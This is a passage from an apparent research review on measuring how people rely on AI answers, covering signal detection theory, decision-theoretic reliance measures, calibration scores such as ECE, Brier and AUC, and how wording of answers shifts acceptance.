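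The best criterion is ln(β)/d′, a formula that also appears in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, which reports a vision experiment. For user A, with equal stakes, the best criterion is −1.87. With that criterion, A would accept 98% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones, and would end with about 80 right answers instead of 78. Someone with A's weak judgement can therefore do little better than copy the model.

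Unequal stakes change the ranking of the three users. After disagreements, A accepts six wrong answers and rejects six right ones, B accepts ten wrong answers, and C rejects twelve right ones. B makes the fewest errors, but C does best once a wrong acceptance does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Peh and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as a threshold for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, unlike every definition based on counts alone.

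### Advice compared with an independent tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions. The participants included doctors diagnosing skin lesions and growths in the colon, and members of the public judging hotel reviews, news headlines and possible deepfake videos. The headline experiment used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, while the others used programs built for one task.

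The researchers compared giving people AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie. They simulated this procedure by pairing people who had answered the same question without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

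People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when the AI was right and rejected it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. The independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of cases where it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues conclude that people given advice are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and accept too little of it. Their pooled percentages suggest that accepting too little is the main problem. People given advice had a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, while the tie-breakers had a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The tie-breakers were hardly better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI much more often, and the AI was usually right.

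About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements, with the AI right in about 21 and wrong in about 13. People given advice ended up right in roughly 17.5 of these 34 cases, and tie-breakers in 21. Someone who always sided with the AI would also have been right in 21, without needing a second person, whom the procedure required in 20% to 49% of cases depending on the dataset.

Results varied widely between tasks around these averages. In the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so participants could have matched the tie-breaking procedure simply by accepting more advice. In the book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and the participants' threshold was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in judgement would have helped. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 groups that received explanations from the AI and found no general rise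 in sensitivity or shift in the threshold.

Two features of the method may make people look more stubborn or less discerning than they were. In four datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing the groups. If everyone in the group without advice already agreed with the AI, nobody could switch to its answer, but the researchers still recorded the acceptance rate as zero. Unanimous agreement is probably more common when the AI is right, so this rule would lower the hit rate more than the false-alarm rate.

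They also averaged people's rates within each dataset, which can hide good judgement if people's thresholds for accepting answers differ. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1, but one accepts nearly every answer (H = 0.98, F = 0.84) and the other almost none (H = 0.16, F = 0.02). Their average rates are H = 0.57 and F = 0.43, which give a d′ of only 0.34.

### A rational user as the yardstick

Signal detection theory describes a user's choices, but a researcher must bring in the stakes and the model's record to say what the user should have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build that comparison into the measure. They treat the user's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations and compare the user with an ideally rational person who must choose one of them. With one point for each right answer, the steps for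 the 100-question example are as follows:

1. **Reliance level.** This is the share of disagreements in which the user chooses the AI's answer. User A does so in 30 of 40, or 75%.
2. **Rational baseline.** A rational person who knew only the overall record would always follow the better of the two sources. Here that is the model, with 80 points.
3. **Rational benchmark.** A rational person who also saw each question, both answers and any explanation would work out which answer was more likely to be right. If that evidence is enough to tell right from wrong, they score 90. They still miss the ten questions on which both sources are wrong.
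4. **Mis-reliant benchmark.** This is the best score that a rational person could get if they had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real user.
5. **Reliance loss.** Subtract the mis-reliant benchmark from the rational benchmark, then divide by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline, which is 10 points here.
6. **Discrimination loss.** Subtract the user's actual score from the mis-reliant benchmark and divide by the same gap.

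| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 75% | 100% | 45% |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The rational person follows the model in exactly the 30 disagreements where it is right. User A also follows it in 30, but the model is wrong in six of those, so A's whole loss comes from poor discrimination. User C follows it in only 18. Nobody who followed the model just 18 times could do better than C, so C's whole loss comes from relying too little. The losses exceed 1 because both users finish below the baseline.

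User B's discrimination loss is 0 because someone who accepts everything has no choice left about which answers to accept. The measure shows how many points a person loses through poor selection at a given reliance level, not how well they can judge answers. Someone who followed the model at random in 75% of disagreements would have an expected discrimination loss of 1.5. At 90%, it would be 0.6, even though the person's judgement had not improved.

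The diagnosis of user A also conflicts with signal detection theory. A's reliance level is perfect by the decision-theoretic measure, but the earlier calculation showed that A would gain about two points by accepting nearly everything. The rational person should accept only 75% of answers because they can identify the other 25% as wrong, which A can't do. A user with zero reliance loss may therefore still gain from changing how much they accept, even without getting better at judging answers.

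Schoeffer and colleagues separate quantity from quality in another way, without needing the user's first answer. They take the share of all the model's answers that a user accepts, find the lowest and highest final accuracy possible at that share, and place the user's actual accuracy between them on a scale from 0 to 1. User A accepts 90 answers, which gives a possible range of 70% to 90%, and scores 0.4. User C's range is 58% to 98%, and C scores 0.5. User B has no score because only one result is possible. The AI's accuracy appears in the formula and helps to set both ends of the range, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe the measure as independent of it. Accepting answers at random doesn't give a fixed score either, so comparisons between experiments need care.

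### The objection to judging reliance by outcomes

Guo and colleagues developed their framework because they think the usual definition of appropriate reliance can produce contradictions. If people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

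User A fits this description. With 78 right answers, A does better than A alone (60) and worse than the model (80). A also accepted 16 of the model's 20 wrong answers and rejected only 6 of its 80 right ones. Both descriptions are true, because a person can accept too many wrong answers and too few right ones. But a designer who responds to "over-reliance" by making A accept less could lower A's score. If A switched to the model's answer half as often in both kinds of disagreement, the final score would fall from 78 to 69. The objection is therefore strong against using one label as a diagnosis and weaker against reporting RAIR and RSR separately.

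The usual definition also judges decisions by how they turned out. Suppose a user knows that the model is right in three quarters of disagreements but can't tell which ones. The user should follow the model every time, but the usual definition counts the quarter in which the model is wrong as over-reliance. It also treats a wrong choice between nearly equal options the same as an obvious mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore count a user as over-relying only if the user's reliance level is higher than the rational person's, and they measure the damage in lost points.

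Counting accepted errors relies on hindsight, but it is still useful because a patient who follows a wrong dose suffers the same harm whether or not the mistake was reasonable. The count captures that harm without requiring assumptions about what the patient could have known. A payoff-based measure is better for assessing whether the patient could have chosen more wisely.

### Three experiments re-analysed

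Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was much better at the task than they were. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone beat the participants in every condition, and that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by combining its answers with the participants'. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people can improve on the AI.

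Participants who were told the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of influential words. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the group that knew the accuracy had less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues infer that the accuracy figure helped people distinguish good advice from bad. This is hard to accept, because the figure was the same for every review and gave no information about any particular one. The participants who saw it also accepted the most advice, which may explain part of the difference, since the example of user B shows that accepting more advice can reduce discrimination loss without better judgement.

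In the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve results further, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than a rational person would have, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following its advice on the wrong questions. An explanation that helped people recognise the AI's likely mistakes could therefore have raised their scores much more than telling them to trust it less.

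A person can get more answers right than the AI by chance, without judging its answers well. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that someone who follows 95 of 100 answers at random, from a system that is right 60% of the time, has a 31.4% chance of outscoring the system. The risk of being misled by such a result is greatest in small samples, so it matters more for one person's score than for a group average.

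The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, asked people to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and another made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, people who had answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the rational level without helping them choose when to follow it. This is some evidence that the two-step protocol itself changes how much people rely on advice.

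### When an answer is worth checking

So far the user has had to accept or reject each answer on sight. In practice they can often look it up, ask someone or test it, at some cost in time or money. For a user who would otherwise accept the answer:

value of a check = probability that the answer is wrong × share of errors that the check would catch × loss avoided by catching one

The check is worth making if this value exceeds its cost. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, acting on an error would cost £200, and a phone call would catch any error. The call is worth £4, so it isn't worth making if it takes £5 of the user's time. If the possible loss is £2,000, the call is worth £40. A check that could not change the user's decision is worth nothing, even if the user learns a lot about the model from it.

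In the 100-question example, the model is wrong in a quarter of the disagreements, so a perfect check on one of them is worth up to a quarter of the loss from an error. The model is also wrong on 10 of the 60 questions where the user agrees with it. An easy enough check would be worthwhile there too, although agreement may make it seem unnecessary. Ordinary over-reliance rates leave out the effort of checking, so accepting an error counts as over-reliance even when finding it would have been more trouble than the error caused.

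Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built a test on this reasoning in which language models take the role of the user. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or pay for a backup. The scenarios state all the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at every point. They scored each choice by its regret, which is its expected total cost minus that of the best available choice, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards.

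In one scenario a partner has three jobs to do, and failures cost 4, 8 and 12 respectively. The model can delegate each job for free or buy a backup that guarantees success, at prices of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. The partner is probably competent, and the result of the first job gives evidence about the third. The expected total cost is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it buys the backup, so a model that buys the backup has a regret of 0.91. Delegating the third job has an expected cost of 3.18 if the partner succeeded at the first, which is less than the backup's 3.5, but 5.88 if the partner failed, which makes the backup better.

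The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios, and many of their mistakes came from needless checking. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague's work. Six of the seven models bought the test, although the information would reduce later expected losses by only 0.046.

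This scenario belonged to a set of 74 in which a model first decided whether to test one of two collaborators. Testing was not worth its price in 32 of them, but the seven models together bought 108 tests in those 32. For 61 of these tests, no result could have lowered later costs. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, also made the opposite mistake, skipping the test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where it was worthwhile.

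A high rate of checking does not prove good judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decisions when the evidence warranted it and kept them otherwise in all 36 pairs of histories that Chu and Huang designed to test this. But it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one pair, it bought a more expensive contract than it needed whether the partner had succeeded or failed. In signal detection terms, it responded to the evidence but required too much of it before relying on the partner.

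In 24 scenarios the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. If the models had erred only in estimating the partner's reliability, this should have removed their mistakes. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, so its errors evidently came partly from turning probabilities into decisions. Guo and colleagues draw the same distinction for people, who may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or judge it correctly and still choose badly.

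### Choosing the payoffs and estimating what the user could know

Payoff-based scores require someone to choose a penalty for each kind of mistake. Chu and Huang could set the penalties because they invented the scenarios and told the models to minimise penalties. People in experiments may have other aims, such as finishing quickly. A participant who earns a few cents per right answer may sensibly decide that a hard question isn't worth another minute, but a researcher who counts only right answers will record a loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent error in someone's decision rule may only mean that the researcher assumed the wrong payoffs.

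The choice of weighting can reverse a ranking of users. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest scoring reliance with F-scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. With equal weight on the two, user A scores 0.87 and user C 0.86. With F0.5, a common variant that puts more weight on avoiding wrong answers, A scores 0.84 and C 0.87. Neither weighting is correct in general, so researchers should report how their conclusions change across a plausible range of weightings.

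Estimating the rational benchmark is harder still. In most experiments every question is different, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right given exactly the same evidence. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. They get the upper bound by treating the experiment's data as if they covered every possible case, which in effect tells the rational person the right answer to each question. They get the lower bound by grouping similar cases, finding the better choice for each group and checking the result on held-out cases.

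Their main figures for the three experiments use the upper bound. This bound gives the rational person the same hindsight they object to in the usual definition, and it can make real users look less discerning than those users could have been with the evidence they had. They report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

The 100-question example shows how much this estimate can affect the results. Suppose that only 5 of the 10 wrong answers in the disagreements contain a visible sign of error and that the other 35 disagreements all look alike. A rational person would then reject those 5 and follow the model in the remaining 35, for a score of 85. The appropriate reliance level rises from 75% to 87.5%, so user A now counts as relying too little, although A's behaviour has not changed. A's discrimination loss falls from 1.2 to 0.69, and A's reliance loss rises from 0 to 0.71.

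User C would now score 78 points, above the mis-reliant benchmark of about 73. That could be luck, or C may have noticed clues that the researcher missed. People using language models can also gather more evidence by asking a follow-up question or opening a cited source. To estimate what a rational user could have known, a researcher must therefore decide how much of this checking to include and how heavily to count the effort it takes.

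## Comparing users' confidence with the answers' accuracy

When researchers count only whether users accept or reject answers, an accepted answer counts the same whether the user barely believes it or is sure of it. The difference matters because confidence affects whether people check an answer before acting on it. Researchers therefore also ask users how likely an answer is to be right, and compare these estimates with the answer key. They can do the same with model confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer being right.

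### Calibration error, Brier score and AUC

For each answer, the three usual scores need a confidence p, between 0 and 1, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the differences: ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in the bin − share right in the bin|.
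- **The Brier score** is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome: Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ number of answers.
- **Area under the curve (AUC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one: AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers).

A perfect judge has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0 and an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible acceptance threshold, so it measures discrimination, as d′ does, but doesn't depend on a single threshold. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so researchers often also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence.

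*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured models' confidence by asking 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and having them state a percentage with each answer. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

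That comparison is harsher than it looks because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Accuracy also complicates comparisons with people. One volunteer got 70.5% of the same questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right and scored 0.103. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored about 0.208 and Gemini about 0.143. Varying their confidence between questions cut the volunteer's score by about half, but Gemini's by only about 28%.

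Calibration can improve a great deal while discrimination barely changes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in a collaborative task. The model's average confidence was 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling its confidence lowered the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, which means that confidence matched accuracy much more closely. The AUC barely moved, from 0.644 to 0.623, so the rescaled confidence was no better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones.

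### What each score means for a user

The formulas are the same for user confidence, except that p now comes from the user. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and three users rate them:

- User D says 70% every time.
- User E says 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right.
- User F says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one.

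| | User D | User E | User F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.294 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1 |

User D is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* about a model that always reports 60% confidence. User F is based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). F's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are poorly calibrated because F is almost certain of answers that are wrong.

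Both properties matter when checking answers costs money. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs £200, and a check that catches every error costs £80. User D thinks each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, which makes a check worth only £60, so D never checks and loses £6,000 on the 30 errors. User E spends £3,200 checking the 40 doubtful answers and loses £1,200 on the six errors among the rest, for a total of £4,400. User F thinks even the most doubtful answers have only a 1% chance of being wrong, so F checks nothing and loses £6,000, the same as D.

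### An experiment with 301 people

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both kinds of confidence on the same answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which they call GPT-4o although it is a smaller model. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

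GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. The most likely letter was the model's answer, and its rescaled probability was the model's confidence. GPT-4o gave short answers to 336 trivia questions, and the researchers measured its confidence with a method called P(True). They showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

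The models also wrote an explanation for each answer. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence. After rating the answer to each exam question, they also chose a final answer themselves. People who rated trivia answers did not choose one, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from looking the answers up.

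The researchers call the difference in ECE between users and the model the "calibration gap", and the difference in AUC the "discrimination gap". *ConfidenceBench* uses "calibration gap" for a different quantity, mean confidence minus accuracy. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Model | Score | Model confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
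|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well. The discrimination gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.19 across the three models. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because users were overconfident, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o. Users who said they knew the subject did little better. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, with no evidence of a real difference.

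Newer evidence suggests that people also have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones with other models. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each shown with an indicator of high or low confidence. Right answers received an average rating of 3.77 (standard deviation 0.85) and wrong ones 3.62 (standard deviation 0.97). If the ratings roughly followed bell curves, this difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 at most.

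### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 other people explanations in nine styles. The model had to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or only a statement of its confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The researchers spread the nine styles evenly over the questions, so the style was unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

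Participants were less confident in answers when the model sounded less sure, and more confident when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their mean AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also found that explanatory text raised confidence without raising accuracy, but their readers were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

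The researchers then used their existing ratings to examine what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence cut-offs for each model and kept only the ratings in which the participant had seen the matching wording. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of unsure explanations when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, of somewhat sure explanations between 0.65 and 0.75, and of sure explanations above 0.75. ECE and AUC improved for all three models.

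The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on the same ratings they then reported, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. For GPT-3.5, users' AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694 with the best cut-offs, but only to 0.649 on average over all the cut-offs tested. ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150 with the best cut-offs and to 0.203 on average. A third experiment, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but the researchers selected the ratings in the same way. Nobody in these experiments used a system whose wording was consistently informative, so we don't know whether people would learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

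Final answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate when the wording matched. Across all the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. The model was right about half the time overall, so participants tended to reject its answers on questions where it was less accurate, but their own answers were even less accurate. Someone who recognises a doubtful answer still has to work out which of the other three options is right. Recognising the doubt would help a person who could check the answer or ask an expert, which this experiment did not allow.

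### Whether model confidence is a sound yardstick

The calibration gap compares users' ECE with the model's, so it changes when either one changes. With matched wording, users' ECE for GPT-4o was 0.111, lower than the model's own 0.141. If users had copied the model's confidence exactly, the gap would have closed but their calibration would have been worse. The gap can also be small when users and the model err in different directions. With ordinary explanations, GPT-4o and its users had nearly equal ECEs, but the model was somewhat underconfident. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, the users scored 0.084 and the model 0.008.

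The model's confidence figure also depends on how researchers obtain it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models the same exam questions and possible answers in two forms, with the answer either presented as the model's own earlier reply or included in the user's message. With P(True), the method that Steyvers and colleagues used for trivia, average confidence was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap was 26.8 points when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a gap of 7.6 points using P(True).

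The first of these changes in presentation also raised the six models' ECE by an average of 0.098. Suppose users have an ECE of 0.26 and a model has an ECE of 0.10. If researchers switched to a form of question that raised the model's ECE to 0.20, the calibration gap would shrink from 0.16 to 0.06, even though users behaved the same way. In the experiment, models rated all four options, including ones they would not have chosen, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary answers.

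How well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy also depends on when the model gives the rating. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUC was 0.50 before, no better than guessing, and 0.79 after. A researcher who used the first figure would conclude that the model's confidence ratings could not help users decide which answers to doubt.

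Many companies do not let outsiders see a model's internal probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what these statements measure. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to show each answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC.

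Some of that difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence would predict withholding perfectly, however inaccurate it was. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that matched their internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would show its answer (median AUC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a model's tendency to commit to an answer, provided that the internal probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether the answer is correct.

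For these four models, internal probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, so Kumaran's finding does not directly undermine their measure. It is a greater problem for anyone repeating their experiment today. Models that reason at length before answering tend to give their final answer a probability close to 1, because the reasoning has already resolved most of the uncertainty. In such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than internal probabilities in four of seven comparisons, and researchers have not agreed on a measure to replace internal probabilities.

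Current models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that they are overconfident on average. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found errors in both directions when it asked six models to match three exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Three short texts cannot show how common this is, but a user who matched DeepSeek V4's confidence on this task would have been far too confident in its answers.

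Another problem with the discrimination gap is that AUC depends partly on skill. Servajean and Servajean explain that a model that is better at a task also has more evidence for judging its own answers. They recommend meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge of that evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ gives the share of the available information reflected in its confidence ratings. In their tests of GPT-5 and two other models, this ratio was always between 0.5 and 1. The measure requires two-choice questions and ratings of one's own answers, so it does not suit people judging a model's replies. Without such a correction, a more skilful model can widen the discrimination gap even when its users judge answers as well as before.

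Closing the discrimination gap would not make users good at spotting errors either. Yona and colleagues report that the AUC of model confidence on factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A user who knew only the model's confidence would face the same trade-off.

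Comparing users' confidence with the answers' accuracy avoids these problems. ECE and AUC calculated from users' confidence do this, since they require the answer key but not the model's confidence. The model's scores are still useful for diagnosis. If the AUC is 0.75 for the model's confidence and 0.59 for its users' confidence, the model's explanations are leaving out information that could help users. If the model's AUC is 0.5, rewording its answers to match its confidence cannot help users decide which answers to doubt.

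Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want every benchmark to report ECE or Brier scores beside accuracy. They say that no major model release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration. These scores would make it easier to judge whether a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, but they would not measure what users believe after reading its answers.

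### Bins and small samples

ECE for the same data can change with the choice of bins. Suppose a user reports 62% confidence in each of 50 answers, of which 39 are right, and 78% confidence in each of another 50, of which 31 are right. With five equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 60% and 80%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With ten, the groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.16. The user is more confident in the less accurate group, and the AUC is 0.40. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins, and also report a smoothed version of ECE.

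Small samples have the opposite effect and make good calibration look poor. Forty answers spread evenly over ten bins leave four in each. If a perfectly calibrated person rates four answers at 70%, the share that is correct can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it will differ from 70% by 19 percentage points on average. If they rated all 40 answers at 70%, the average difference would be about 6 points. With so few answers, ECE therefore tends to be higher for people who use more of the scale, even if they are equally well calibrated.

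Steyvers and colleagues avoided much of this noise by calculating ECE for whole groups, but a group can be well calibrated when its members are not. For example, two people might each rate 100 answers at 80%, with 95 of the answers right for the first person and 65 for the second. Together they have 160 right answers out of 200, or 80%, so the group's ECE is 0 even though each person's is 0.15. The first person will check too many answers and the second too few.

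Researchers can calculate AUC for each person and then average the results, which allows for people using the scale differently. One person's AUC is still unreliable. With 22 right and 18 wrong answers, roughly what a participant saw from GPT-3.5, someone who rated at random would have an AUC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of cases. The group averages near 0.59 are much more stable, but they don't show whether everyone could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance or only a few people could, but did it well.

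When people answer very few questions, AUC often can't be calculated for each person, because the formula needs at least one right and one wrong answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured people's confidence in their own answers to a six-question test and could calculate AUC for only 401 of 704 participants. In the group that had studied without AI, the mean AUC was 0.75 and the standard deviation was 0.28. Accurate models also leave few errors to rate, as they do for RSR. If a model is 98% accurate and each participant sees 40 randomly chosen answers, about 45% of participants will see no wrong answers.

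The treatment of ties also matters, because people favour round numbers and so often give the same confidence rating to different answers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives tied pairs no credit. Under it, user D would have an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5, and user E would have 0.62 instead of 0.79. The standard statistic they name counts ties as half, so they may have left out ties only in the printed formula. If they used the printed formula in their calculations, it would have lowered users' scores more than the models', because the models' internal probabilities rarely tie.

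### Questions chosen to vary in difficulty

Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread model confidence as evenly as possible, so that participants would see answers the model was unsure of as well as ones it was confident in. Confidence is not spread evenly on ordinary questions, and GPT-4o was right on 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those chosen for the experiment. A person who knew the model's usual accuracy and always gave 85% as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated on average for the larger sample, but would have an ECE of 0.22 in the experiment. The reported ECE may therefore overstate how much people overestimate such a model in everyday use.

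The selection also affected the models' scores. GPT-4o's AUC fell from 0.85 on the larger sample to 0.78 on the chosen questions, while PaLM 2's rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75. Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting each answer according to how common its level of model confidence is in the full set of questions. As with the hotel reviews, the correction assumes that people would behave the same way with the model's usual mix of answers.

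## Measuring how wording and presentation change reliance

The same answer can open with "I'm certain" or "I think", come with or without an explanation, and end with a warning or a cheerful offer of more help. If such details change what users accept, a developer can make people rely on a model more or less without changing its accuracy. Researchers test this by varying the wording and presentation of answers while keeping their correctness fixed, and recording how often people accept them. They need to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because the overall rate doesn't show whether people have become better at judging answers or just more willing to agree.

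### Reading a change in acceptance

Suppose that when a model states its answers plainly, people accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares this with three other ways of presenting the same answers. Each question has two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| Presentation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy if half the answers are right | Final accuracy if 90% are right |
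|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| Friendly | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Hedged | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| With evidence | 75% | 40% | 67.5% | 73.5% |

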